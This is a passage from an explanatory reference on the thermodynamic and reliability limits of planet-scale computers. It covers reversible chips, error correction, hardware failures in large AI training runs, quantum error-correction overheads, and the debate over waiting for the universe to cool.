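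Sandberg's other option for a planet-sized machine, mostly passive storage, also fits Earley's bound. An irreversible machine can run only as many processors at once as would fit in a thin outer shell, and Earley suggests using the rest of its volume for memory. If reversible processors could be built, they would be a better use of that space, although the machine would still need plenty of memory for Bennett's histories and snapshots.

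Running slowly also makes it easier to keep processors in step across a machine this big. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross a planet, so Sandberg calculates that processors on opposite sides can stay in step only if they run at 25 cycles per second or less. In the time light takes to cross, a processor running at a billion cycles per second completes 40 million cycles, while the half-hertz devices in the table above complete a fiftieth of a cycle.

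### What engineers have built

The designs best suited to a planet-sized machine exist only on paper. Ralph Merkle and colleagues have designed mechanical logic made of rigid links and rotary joints, which could in principle be as small as molecules. Such parts would lose very little energy if they moved slowly, but nobody has built the molecular version.

Adiabatic circuits use ordinary transistors and have got further. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programs have made test chips. Many of the chips worked as intended, but none led to anything complex enough to sell. One of the best-known circuit families is Frank's two-level adiabatic logic (2LAL). Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have simulated a simple 2LAL circuit (Sandia News, *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*).

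Frank is now at Vaire, which started in London in 2021. By May 2025, early tests of Vaire's chip components suggested they could halve the electricity needed for many computations, according to the company (Kahn, 2025). In August 2025, Vaire tested a complete chip called Ice River. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

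Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the company made Ice River with a 22-nanometer process, which is well behind the leading edge, and ran it at 500 megahertz. The chip achieved an "energy-recovery factor" of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy the chip used, these figures mean savings of 44% and 29% (calculated for this reference). The adder's saving is close to the 30% in Science News and is the better guide, since an array of capacitors doesn't compute anything.

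Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator, which recycles the energy, and had kept the logic simple. The team planned to concentrate on the logic in its next chip. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept rather than a product.

A 30% saving is an achievement for a chip that includes its own resonator, but it is tiny compared with the factor of 230,000 between a fast gate's energy use and the Landauer limit. If a builder had nothing better than Ice River, reversible computing would hardly change any of the limits in this report.

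A shortage of design software has been another obstacle, and engineers have mostly laid out adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton's program, RENESIS, converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible adiabatic one and is designed to minimize its energy. Its optional optimization passes improved 15 of 19 circuits that were not used to develop the program. With the best setting for each circuit, the median energy was 91% of that with the default settings.

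### Clocks, chips and leaks

Skeptics doubt that reversible hardware can ever deliver the large savings the theory allows, in large part because of the power supply. An adiabatic circuit needs a supply voltage that rises and falls smoothly in two, four or eight staggered phases, and the supply has to take the energy back at the end of every cycle. DeBenedictis points out that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into a conventional one. The saving therefore depends entirely on how much of that power the supply recovers.

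The power supply usually stores the energy in an inductor, a coil or strip of metal that carries a current. A circuit loses about 2π/Q of its energy each cycle, where Q is the inductor's quality factor. With a Q of 100, it would lose about 6% per cycle even if the chip's logic were perfect (calculated for this reference). DeBenedictis thinks this is the main reason earlier test chips led nowhere.

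The paper proposes inductors made of superconducting film, which would lose much less energy and store more in the same area. One layer of film would be enough for an existing chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin, but a high-end AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds. The film also has to stay cold, and even an ideal refrigerator uses 74 joules to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a radiator at 300 kelvin. Some superconductors work at 77 kelvin, which would reduce this to 2.9 joules (both figures calculated for this reference).

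Slowness is a more obvious drawback. Most adiabatic designs also carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Thornton doubts that anyone will build a general-purpose adiabatic processor and expects the circuits to suit repetitive jobs that keep the hardware busy. The usual reply is that AI is largely such a job, because many processors can work on it at once. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that slow reversible chips might need so little cooling that designers could pack them closer together, reducing the time and energy needed to move data.

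That reply is physically sound, but following it would lose money at today's prices. Forethought allows $25.6 million for a megawatt of computing hardware. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of electricity costs about $3.5 million over five years. An operator who bought twice as many chips to halve the electricity bill would spend an extra $25.6 million to save less than $2 million (calculated for this reference). In *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*, TechRadar also doubts that Ice River will persuade the largest data center companies to invest. An AI with its own factories wouldn't pay these prices. If it had plenty of matter but couldn't get rid of more heat, it would find slow chips much more attractive than any company does now.

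Even for such an AI, some problems would not divide neatly among slow processors. A calculation with a trillion steps that must happen in order would take more than 60,000 years on the half-hertz devices in the table (calculated for this reference). Earley proposes surrounding a slow reversible interior with a thin shell of fast irreversible processors. The shell would use some of the heat budget, but the builder would need it only for urgent work.

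Leakage is harder to answer. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, so it leaks more energy per operation as the machine slows down. In DeBenedictis's illustrative figures, a conventional chip loses a fifth of its power this way. If the devices in the table leaked that much, they would release the least heat per operation at 500 megahertz, and slowing down from a gigahertz would cut that heat by only 20%. To run at 100 kilohertz within the same heat limit, as in the third row, they would have to leak at least 25 million times less (calculated for this reference).

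Designers can reduce current leakage by choosing transistors that leak less and by cooling them. Mechanical logic would have no current to leak, so it might suit a very slow machine better than transistors. But radioactive decay inside the machine would still occasionally damage its parts, and each repair would release heat.

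## How much hardware and energy would error correction take?

Correcting random bit errors would take very little energy, even in a machine that used the whole Earth, as long as the hardware was good. Repairing damaged parts would take much more. Repairs would use energy even when the machine wasn't computing, which limits how much hardware is worth running. If parts wore out as fast as present chips do, a machine that gave off 10¹⁵ watts would gain nothing from using more than a billionth of the Earth's mass.

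### Errors from heat

A stored bit has two stable states with an energy barrier between them, like the two wells that held the silica bead in the Landauer experiment. Random thermal motion occasionally carries a bit over its barrier. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives the chance of this as proportional to e^(−E/kT), where E is the height of the barrier.

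Suppose each of the 6 × 10³⁹ devices in the Earth-sized machine from the previous section stores one bit. Thermal motion gives each bit perhaps ν = 10¹² chances a second to cross, roughly the rate at which atoms vibrate. For N bits to survive a time t with less than one expected error, Nνt × e^(−E/kT) must be below 1, so

E > kT ln(Nνt).

To protect a planet's worth of bits for a year, each bit needs an energy barrier of 137 kT, only three times the 45 kT that a single bit on its own would need. At 300 kelvin, 137 kT is 3.5 electronvolts, about the strength of one bond between carbon atoms. The fast logic gate described earlier uses more than a thousand times that much energy each time it switches (all calculated for this reference).

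To keep errors rare, a hotter machine would need barriers raised in proportion to its temperature. With the same 3.5-electronvolt barriers at 600 kelvin, the machine would make about 10²² errors a second, but erasing one bit for each error would take only 80 watts at the Landauer limit. At 1,000 kelvin, each bit would flip about once a week, and the erasures would take at least 10¹⁴ watts (calculated for this reference).

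### Tunneling, radiation and wear

A particle can also tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to cross. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance at about e^(−2r√(2mE)/ħ), where m is the mass of whatever stores the bit, r is the size of the bit, E is the height of the barrier and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For an electron and a 3.5-electronvolt barrier one nanometer wide, this is about four in a billion per attempt, so at 10¹² attempts a second the electron would tunnel thousands of times a second. The barrier would have to be seven nanometers wide to make tunneling as rare as thermal errors. A carbon atom is much heavier, and its chance of tunneling through one nanometer is about 10⁻¹²³⁵ (calculated for this reference). A builder can therefore practically eliminate tunneling by making the bits slightly larger or storing them in heavier particles.

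Radiation is harder to avoid, because a single radioactive decay releases about a million times the energy of the barrier. The rocky part of the Earth contains about 20 parts per billion of uranium and 80 of thorium, which produce about four alpha decays per second in each kilogram. A device weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms would have one decay every eight million years on average. But if each decay ruined one device, and rebuilding it took 100 megajoules per kilogram, a machine made from all this rock would need 1.6 × 10¹⁸ watts for repairs (calculated for this reference). That is over a thousand times Freitas's limit for heat released on Earth. A builder would do better to remove the uranium and thorium first, and might use them as fuel.

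Parts also wear out as currents and heat slowly move their atoms around. Forethought assumes that satellites lose 9% of their computing capacity a year, which implies an average life of about 11 years.

### Why repair gives off heat

Suppose a computer stores each bit as three copies, 000 or 111. If noise flips one copy of 000, a majority vote restores it. The vote turns 000, 100, 010 and 001 all into 000. It is irreversible because the result doesn't show which of the four states came before.

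A reversible computer can make the same repair by first recording in two blank bits which copy, if any, disagrees. It can then flip the faulty copy back without losing information, but the two bits still hold a record of the error. Sandberg and colleagues note that this only postpones the energy use, because the machine has to reset those bits before it can use them again.

Bennett's method of clearing memory by running the calculation backwards can't clear the record of an error. The machine can undo its own steps, but the error came from outside, and nothing else in memory could be used to reconstruct it. The machine therefore has to erase the record, which releases heat.

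The heat can be small when errors are rare. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, the record nearly always shows "no error" and contains only 0.034 bits of information on average. A machine that compressed many such records before erasing them would release at least 0.034 kT ln 2 per check. Resetting both bits of the record after every check would release nearly 60 times as much (calculated for this reference).

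### Running out of blank bits

What if a reversible computer never erased its error records? Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, studied a circuit that receives all its bits at the start and can use only reversible gates. Noise flips each bit with probability p at every time step. They proved that each step of noise leaves at most (1 − 2p)² of the information in the machine, and reversible gates can't bring any of it back. After m steps, a machine with n bits has at most

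n(1 − 2p)^(2m)

bits of information left.

With 6 × 10³⁹ bits and an error rate of one in a thousand, less than one bit of information would remain after about 22,900 steps. A second Earth's worth of hardware would add only 173 steps. The paper also describes a circuit that survives for a while by starting with a huge number of copies and keeping a third of them after each vote. With the same number of bits, it would last about 83 steps (all step counts were calculated for this reference). *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) extends the result to grids of cells that update themselves by a reversible local rule.

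The proof assumes that the circuit can't take in fresh blank bits during the calculation. Aharonov and colleagues point out that the limit disappears if it can. A real machine could get blank bits by erasing old ones, as long as it could get rid of the resulting heat.

The type of noise matters too. In *Quantum Refrigerator* (2013), Ben Or, Gottesman and Hassidim study quantum computers that get no fresh quantum bits (qubits). If noise randomizes the qubits completely, the time the machine can compute grows only with the logarithm of the number of qubits. But if idle qubits tend to decay to the same known state, the machine can use the decay to make fresh ones and keep computing for an exponentially long time. It still needs cooling, because the decaying qubits pass their disorder to the surroundings.

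### Redundancy grows slowly

Unreliable parts can make a reliable computer if they have a supply of blank bits. John von Neumann argued this in 1952, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous. As *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) explains, the error rate of each gate has to be below a fixed threshold. Simulating a circuit of N perfect gates then takes a number of noisy gates proportional to N log(N/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer.

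Large machines are practical because the number of noisy gates needed per perfect gate grows only with the logarithm of the total number of gates. For a 1% chance of failure, going from 10²⁰ gates to 10⁴⁰ less than doubles that number (calculated for this reference). The threshold theorem for quantum computers gives a similar result, with an overhead that grows as a power of the logarithm.

A planet-sized machine couldn't rely on a central controller to find its errors, because signals take too long to cross it. Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, describes how neighboring cells can correct each other. If the cells sit in a line and each copies the majority of itself and its two neighbors, a patch of wrong values can persist and grow, because its ends move at random. In a flat grid, a square patch of errors survives a majority vote among each cell and its four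 neighbors. Andrei Toom found that an asymmetric vote, among each cell and its neighbors to the north and east, removes the patch starting from one corner. If errors are rare enough, an infinite grid using this rule can store a bit forever.

These theorems generally assume that errors are independent or only weakly related. An asteroid impact would destroy neighboring copies together, so a careful builder would also keep copies far apart.

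### Lloyd's laptop

The machine also has to expel errors fast enough. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd imagines a one-kilogram, one-liter computer that uses all its mass as energy. Quantum mechanics would allow it 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory would be at 590 million kelvin, like "a thermonuclear explosion", and it could expel errors only by radiating them from its surface.

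That surface could carry away about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second, so the laptop could tolerate only about one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Removing errors at that rate would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd concludes that such a computer would have to run slower than quantum mechanics allows.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary machines, but the required error rate is much easier to achieve. The Earth-sized reversible machine in the previous section does 3 × 10³⁹ operations per second and gives off 10¹⁵ watts of heat. If all that heat came from erasing errors at 300 kelvin, the machine could make at most one error in every 8,600 operations (calculated for this reference).

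Today's chips are far more reliable than that. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 chips and blamed six interruptions in 54 days on silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without reporting a fault. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is one interruption per 5 × 10²⁴ operations (calculated for this reference). Some errors surely went unnoticed, but even if the real rate were a billion times higher, the heat from erasing them would be trivial.

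### What failures cost today

The larger overhead is finding and replacing bad hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with very large training runs. With 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, something fails every 18 minutes, or once per GPU every 3.4 years. In the usual method, all the GPUs stop and restart from the last saved state. This takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for useful work.

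They solved this by dividing the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When one GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others keep running. The stall fell to 3 minutes and useful time rose to 80%. A job on 32,000 GPUs had already reached 95% to 97% with ordinary restarts.

At the same failure rate, a million GPUs would have a failure every 1.8 minutes, so even the 3-minute stall would stop all progress (calculated for this reference). Better design can fix this by not making the whole machine wait after each failure. A planet-sized machine would have to keep running by working around its broken parts.

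In the 32,000-GPU job, 78% of interruptions came from hardware, most often from the GPUs' memory. Silent corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5%, and the engineers traced all of them to seven host machines. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of two trillion jumped to enormous values. Finding the cause of such faults took from several hours to several days.

Errors this concentrated come from bad parts, so replacing those parts makes more sense than duplicating every calculation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that error-correcting codes in memory don't catch these faults, and that heat and heavy use make them more likely.

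### Quantum computers

Quantum computers need far more error correction because their bits are fragile. The two states of a spin qubit, which stores information in the spin of an electron, differ in energy by only about 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, and thermal energy is nearly that large even at one kelvin.

Engineers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. The best-known method, the surface code, uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits for each logical one, according to *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026). The number d, called the distance, measures how many errors it takes to fool the code. *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect* (2026) gives the logical error rate as roughly

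(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. If p is a tenth of the threshold, a distance of 25 gives an error rate of 10⁻¹³ and takes 1,249 physical qubits. Reducing the error rate by another factor of 10²⁰ would take 8,449, less than seven times as many (calculated for this reference).

Better codes have greatly reduced these numbers in theory. A common benchmark is breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) reports that the estimated number of physical qubits fell from about a billion in 2010 to a million in 2025, and to 100,000 or fewer with newer codes. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) lowers the estimate to 22,593, with a running time of 3.14 days. Cat qubits suppress one of the two main types of error by design, and in this scheme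 a logical qubit in storage needs 12.5 of them.

Estimates of power also differ widely. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) compares two estimates for the same 20-million-qubit machine. Extrapolating from existing refrigerators gives about 6 watts per physical qubit, or 125 megawatts in total. Assuming that engineers optimize the whole system together gives 1 to 2 milliwatts per qubit, or 20 to 40 kilowatts in total. *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation* (Santos, Nath and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 100 kilowatts for a million spin qubits, or about 0.1 watts per qubit, which is between the other two estimates.

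Much of that power goes to control electronics and to decoding, the classical calculation that works out which errors occurred. Santos and colleagues find that letting qubits share control lines in the best proportion would cut energy use about a hundredfold. But much of the remaining power is static, because the refrigerators and electronics have to stay on even when the computer is idle.

The philosopher of physics Amit Hagar doubts that the threshold theorem settles how much hardware and energy error correction will take. In *The Threshold Theorem in Watts*, Hagar (2026) argues that the theorem leaves out the substantial resources needed for several things it assumes, including fresh cold qubits, instant decoding and a device whose settings never drift. Google's Willow chip needed three recalibrations in a 15-hour test. It also had unexplained bursts of errors about once an hour, which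 currently prevent the error rate from falling below about 10⁻¹⁰ in one type of code. Hagar acknowledges that Willow's error correction still worked about equally well throughout the test. Hagar doesn't claim that large quantum computers will fail, but wants engineers to measure how many watts each tenfold reduction in errors takes. Those measurements would be more informative than the present estimates, which are all for machines nobody has built.

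### When more matter stops helping

Static loss is the power a device uses just to stay intact and correct, whether or not it computes. The previous section's model left it out, so throughput rose with every extra device. If each device also has a static loss of s watts, the heat from N devices running at f operations per second is

P = N(cf² + s).

Solving for f and multiplying by N gives

throughput = √((NP − N²s)/c).

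With few devices, this is close to the earlier formula, √(NP/c). But N²s grows faster than NP, and when N reaches P/s, static loss uses the whole heat budget and the machine can't compute at all. Throughput is highest exactly halfway, at

N = P/(2s).

At that point, half of the heat comes from computing and half from static loss. Adding more devices would lower throughput, so the builder would have no use for more atoms as running hardware. Half as many devices would still give 87% of the maximum throughput (calculated for this reference), so a builder that found matter at all hard to collect would probably stop well before reaching that maximum.

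The table shows the best amount of hardware for a heat budget of 10¹⁵ watts. The devices are the 10⁻¹⁵-kilogram ones from the previous section, and rebuilding them still takes 100 megajoules per kilogram. Each row was calculated for this reference and includes only one source of static loss.

| Source of static loss | Loss per device | Best number of devices | Mass | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
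| Leakage, at a fifth of a present chip's power | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ W | 3 × 10²¹ | 3,000 tonnes | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Rebuilding each device every 11 years | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ W | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ kg | 3.7 × 10³⁴ |
| Rebuilding after alpha decays in ordinary rock | 3.9 × 10⁻²² W | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1.3 × 10²¹ kg | 3 × 10³⁷ |
| Erasing one bit every ten hours at the Landauer limit | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ W | 6 × 10³⁹ | 6 × 10²⁴ kg (the whole Earth) | 2 × 10³⁹ |

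The mass in the second row equals that of a silicon cube nine kilometers on a side. Using the whole Earth on this budget would be worthwhile only if each device lasted about 38 billion years between rebuilds (calculated for this reference).

The best number of devices is proportional to the heat budget, P, so a machine with more radiator area could use more matter. Its maximum throughput, P/(2√(cs)), is also proportional to P and therefore to the area. *Engines of Parsimony* derives this area limit for machines whose errors build up steadily with time. Well-isolated quantum machines could be an exception. Over very short intervals, their chance of error grows with the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the overall error rate.

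Better technology could reduce most static losses. Leakage depends on transistor design, and a builder could purify the materials and make the parts last longer. Erasing each bit of error record would still take at least kT ln 2 of energy, but high barriers could make thermal errors so rare that this would hardly matter. Known physics doesn't seem to set a minimum for s high enough to protect the planet.

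Extra matter could also make each device sturdier, for instance by shielding it from radiation. The formula assumes each device has a fixed mass, so it can't be used to work out when adding this matter would be worthwhile.

Improving reliability gives diminishing returns. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) finds that making a device ten times as efficient requires its leakage rate to fall a hundredfold relative to its switching speed. In the model here, cutting static loss by a factor of 100 raises the maximum throughput tenfold, but reaching that maximum takes 100 times as much matter. A builder with more reliable hardware would therefore want to use far more of the planet.

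## Does it pay to wait until the universe is colder?

Even a very reliable planet-sized computer would have to erase records of its errors. By the Landauer limit, a joule can erase more bits when the heat escapes to colder surroundings. The universe is slowly cooling, so some researchers have argued that a builder could get 10³⁰ times as much computation from its fuel by saving it for about a trillion years. Critics reply that the builder could start at once and lose nothing, as long as it kept control of its waste heat.

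### Why a refrigerator doesn't help

Refrigerating the processors looks like a way to get the benefit without the wait. When a chip at temperature T_c erases one bit, it gives off at least kT_c ln 2 of heat. To move that heat to a radiator at a higher temperature T_h, an ideal refrigerator needs T_h/T_c − 1 joules of work for each joule of heat. The radiator has to shed both the heat and the work, which add up to

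kT_c ln 2 × (1 + T_h/T_c − 1) = kT_h ln 2.

Cooling the chip doesn't reduce the total energy needed to erase a bit. With a chip at 3 kelvin and a radiator at 300 kelvin, the erasure takes 1% of the energy it would take at 300 kelvin, but the refrigerator uses the other 99%. Cooling the chip can still be worthwhile, because a cold chip makes fewer errors and so has fewer bits to erase.

The energy needed therefore depends on the temperature of the coldest place where the builder can dump heat. In deep space, that is usually the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, now at 2.725 kelvin. At that temperature, a joule could erase 3.8 × 10²² bits, about 110 times as many as at 300 kelvin (calculated for this reference).

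### The coldest the universe will get

The expansion of the universe stretches the background radiation and cools it. At the present rate, its temperature halves about every 10 billion years. Because the expansion is accelerating, there is a horizon around us, and nothing beyond it can ever reach us. Theory predicts that this horizon gives off radiation at a constant temperature, which limits how cold the background can get. Sandberg and colleagues put this temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin and estimate that the background will reach it in about 1.4 trillion years. That much cooling takes about a hundred halvings, so at 10 billion years each, the wait should be closer to one trillion years (calculated for this reference).

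The universe may take far longer to cool. Ćirković and Radujkov point out in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* that other sources of radiation, possibly including evaporating black holes, will keep it warmer long after the original background has faded.

This minimum temperature also matters in an older debate about whether life could last forever. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined creatures that slowed down as the universe cooled. If they thought at a speed proportional to their temperature, their heat output would fall with the square of the temperature, so each thought would take less energy. But the most heat they could radiate would fall with the cube of the temperature, so eventually they would be unable to cool themselves. Dyson's solution was for them to hibernate for a growing share of the time while their radiators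 ran continuously. If their temperature fell with time t as t⁻ᵖ, with p between 1/3 and 1/2, they could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite amount of energy. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in less than five hours.

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), showed that this strategy fails if the expansion keeps accelerating. The horizon's radiation would keep any radiator from cooling below a minimum temperature, so each thought would need a minimum amount of energy and a finite supply would run out. They also raised objections that don't depend on the horizon. The alarm clock that wakes the sleepers needs energy and will eventually break, and a mind with finite memory has to erase old data to store new data. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson later argued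 that the core of the idea could still work with analog computers, though not if the acceleration continues.

### The aestivation hypothesis

Sandberg and colleagues argue that if the total amount of computation is finite, a civilization would get the most from its energy by waiting to use it until the universe is close to its minimum temperature. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer. The cosmic background is now about 10³⁰ times as hot as it will finally be, so a joule would eventually erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. The energy in the Earth's mass could then erase more bits than the energy in all the matter in the observable universe could today.

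Waiting for the universe to cool has been proposed as a possible answer to the Fermi question, which asks why we see no sign of aliens. Older civilizations may have already spread through space, taken what they wanted and gone to sleep. This explanation requires that such civilizations exist, can expand, keep their own members from starting their computations early and defend their territory for a trillion years. At least some must choose to sleep, and they must be almost invisible while they do. A mind running as software could pause itself, so the wait needn't feel long.

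The hypothesis predicts that sleepers would want to stop processes that permanently waste resources, such as galaxies ejecting matter into intergalactic space. Astronomers have seen no sign of engineering on that scale, and Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers nearby must not care much about those losses.

The sleepers would lose little to ordinary starlight, because a star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into energy over its life. But this assumes that they can eventually convert the rest of the mass into energy too. Sleepers that could only fuse hydrogen would lose most of their fuel. By the figures in the same paper, hydrogen will make up about 20% of ordinary matter after a trillion years, compared with 71% of the Sun's gas now. They would have to put out the stars before going to sleep, which would be easy to notice.

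### Cold machines are slow

The number of erasures per second that a radiator of fixed area can support is proportional to the cube of its temperature (see the section on cooling). The table, calculated for this reference, gives the maximum rate for a radiator with the Earth's surface area. It ignores radiation from the sky, so the real figures would be lower.

| Temperature | When the background reaches it | Erasures per joule | Erasures per second |
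|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | – | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10³⁷ |
| 2.7 K | now | 3.8 × 10²² | 6 × 10³¹ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | in 280 billion years | 10³¹ | 3 million |
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | in about a trillion years | 3.9 × 10⁵² | less than one every 10⁵⁰ years |

At 10⁻⁸ kelvin, a computer as big as the Earth could erase only about as many bits per second as there are in a large photograph. The limit in the last row is even worse than it looks, because thermal radiation at that row's temperature has a wavelength of about 10²⁷ meters, several times the distance to the cosmic horizon, and a radiator much smaller than the wavelength works very badly.

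Sandberg and colleagues recognise that cold machines are slow. They imagine one the size of a supercluster of galaxies, about 330 million light-years across, which would still need 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure at 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, and at that temperature the gain from waiting is a factor of about 270 million rather than 10³⁰ (calculated for this reference).

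A deadline reduces the gain further. Some theories predict that protons decay, and the paper considers a machine that has to finish within 10³³ years. To use all its energy in time, the supercluster would have to run at 5.7 × 10²¹ watts, which would keep it at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin. It would do about 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ erasures, only about 360,000 times as many as the same energy could do at today's background temperature. The paper gives a figure of 10⁸⁰ erasures, which does not follow from its formula.

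A planet would gain far less by waiting. If an Earth-sized machine could convert the Earth's whole mass into energy and had the same deadline, it would have to run on 17 watts. That would keep it at 0.028 kelvin, so waiting would increase its total computation about a hundredfold. To gain another factor of ten, it would need 10,000 times the radiator area (all calculated for this reference).

Waiting also doesn't help a machine limited by cooling, because radiation from the sky already has almost no effect on how fast a radiator at 300 kelvin loses heat.

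Giant black holes are already colder than the background radiation, as Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote. A black hole of a billion solar masses has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, and the smaller one at the center of our galaxy about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin (calculated for this reference). A builder that could send its waste heat into one of these wouldn't need to wait hundreds of billions of years for a cold sky, but the nearest is 26,000 light-years away.

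### Paying with order instead of energy

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting rests on a mistake about which resource a computer uses up. That resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy can still increase without a change in its energy. The energy itself doesn't disappear when a computer uses it.

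A blank memory is the simplest example. A machine can swap a random bit from its error record for one of the memory's zeros. The swap uses up a zero, but it is reversible, so it need not release any heat. One bit of negentropy therefore removes one bit of error at any temperature.

Heat can do this job too. An engine running between a liter of water at 350 kelvin and another at 300 kelvin can power a device that moves disorder from a computer's memory into the water, until both liters are at 325 kelvin. The water then has the same total energy as before, but its entropy has risen by 25 joules per kelvin, enough to clear 2.6 × 10²⁴ bits whatever the temperature of the sky (calculated for this reference, assuming ideal equipment).

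To reproduce the argument for waiting, Bennett and colleagues had to assume an odd kind of energy store, one that can supply a lot of work but can't absorb any disorder. The builder then has to push all its disorder into the background radiation, which takes less energy once the universe is colder. But today's universe is full of things that are out of balance with each other and can therefore absorb disorder, and a builder can use them at any time.

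The disagreement predates the paper on aestivation. In the mailing-list discussion *for the fermi paradox fans*, Sandberg (2014) asked how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the cosmic background, and suspected that stores of negentropy would be easier to make in the far future. Hanson (2014) replied that the background is like a huge memory full of zeros. He also thought that the main limit on when a civilization could use its negentropy would be the time it takes to build enormous black holes and extract energy from them.

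### Greedy and patient builders

Waiting does pay once the builder has used up every difference within its own matter. Bennett and colleagues consider a store of matter that is all at one temperature, T_R, under a colder sky at temperature T. An engine running between the two can power at most

N = (C/k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

erasures, where C is the store's heat capacity. A greedy builder runs the engine whenever the sky is colder than the store. A patient one insulates the store and runs the engine once, when the sky has stopped cooling.

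With the store at 300 kelvin and the sky at 2.725 kelvin, the second bracket comes to 104. The greedy builder collects this at once, which leaves its store as cold as the sky, and it gets very little afterwards. Running the engine each time the sky cools by another 10% adds a total of 3.8 over about 660 more rounds, while running it after every 1% of cooling adds only 0.35 over 6,900 rounds. The patient builder gets about 10³² from its single run, or 10³⁰ times as much as the greedy one (all calculated for this reference).

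But a builder can also compute now without losing the gain from waiting. Suppose it has a charged battery and an insulated block of rock with heat capacity C at temperature T₁. It uses the battery to erase bits today and puts the heat into the rock, which warms to T₂. This erases (C/k ln 2) × ln(T₂/T₁) bits. When the sky is cold, it runs an engine on the warm rock and uses the work to erase more bits. The total is exactly what it would have erased by leaving the battery and rock untouched until then (calculated for this reference from the formula above, assuming perfect insulation and ideal engines). The builder ends up with fewer erasures only if the heat escapes while the sky is still warm.

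Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting gives no advantage until two conditions hold:

1. The builder controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop any negentropy going to waste within the matter or through heat leaking into the background.
2. It has used up all the differences within that matter, so that everything is at the same temperature.

Neither is close to true today. Stars are radiating light into cold space, and a builder that waited while they did would lose negentropy it could have used.

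Running slowly still helps, because reversible steps waste less when they take longer. Hanson points out in the blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that this is a reason to start soon, since a slow machine needs more time. But if errors appear at a constant rate, more of them build up during a slower step, so an intermediate speed uses the least negentropy.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković do not seem to have published a direct answer, though Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized the original argument fairly. In a later paper, *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), Sandberg and Manheim say that nobody can correct errors forever on a finite supply of "energy or negentropy". This claim is compatible with both positions, and the paper doesn't discuss waiting.

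The critics are right about the thermodynamics, but their alternative would need very good insulation. The planet-sized computers in the earlier sections radiate their heat straight into space, which Bennett and colleagues say a careful builder would avoid. If such a machine kept its heat instead, an Earth's mass of rock could absorb about 6 × 10²⁷ joules per kelvin. At 10¹⁵ watts, it would warm by one kelvin every 190,000 years, and the heat from all the deuterium in the oceans would warm it by about 2,600 kelvin (calculated for this reference, assuming 1,000 joules per kilogram per kelvin). The rock could hold that heat, but the builder would have to keep it from leaking out for hundreds of billions of years. Bennett and colleagues list the limits of insulation among the problems they leave open, and they aren't sure that waiting would be worthwhile in a more realistic model, even under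 their two conditions.

### A use for inert matter

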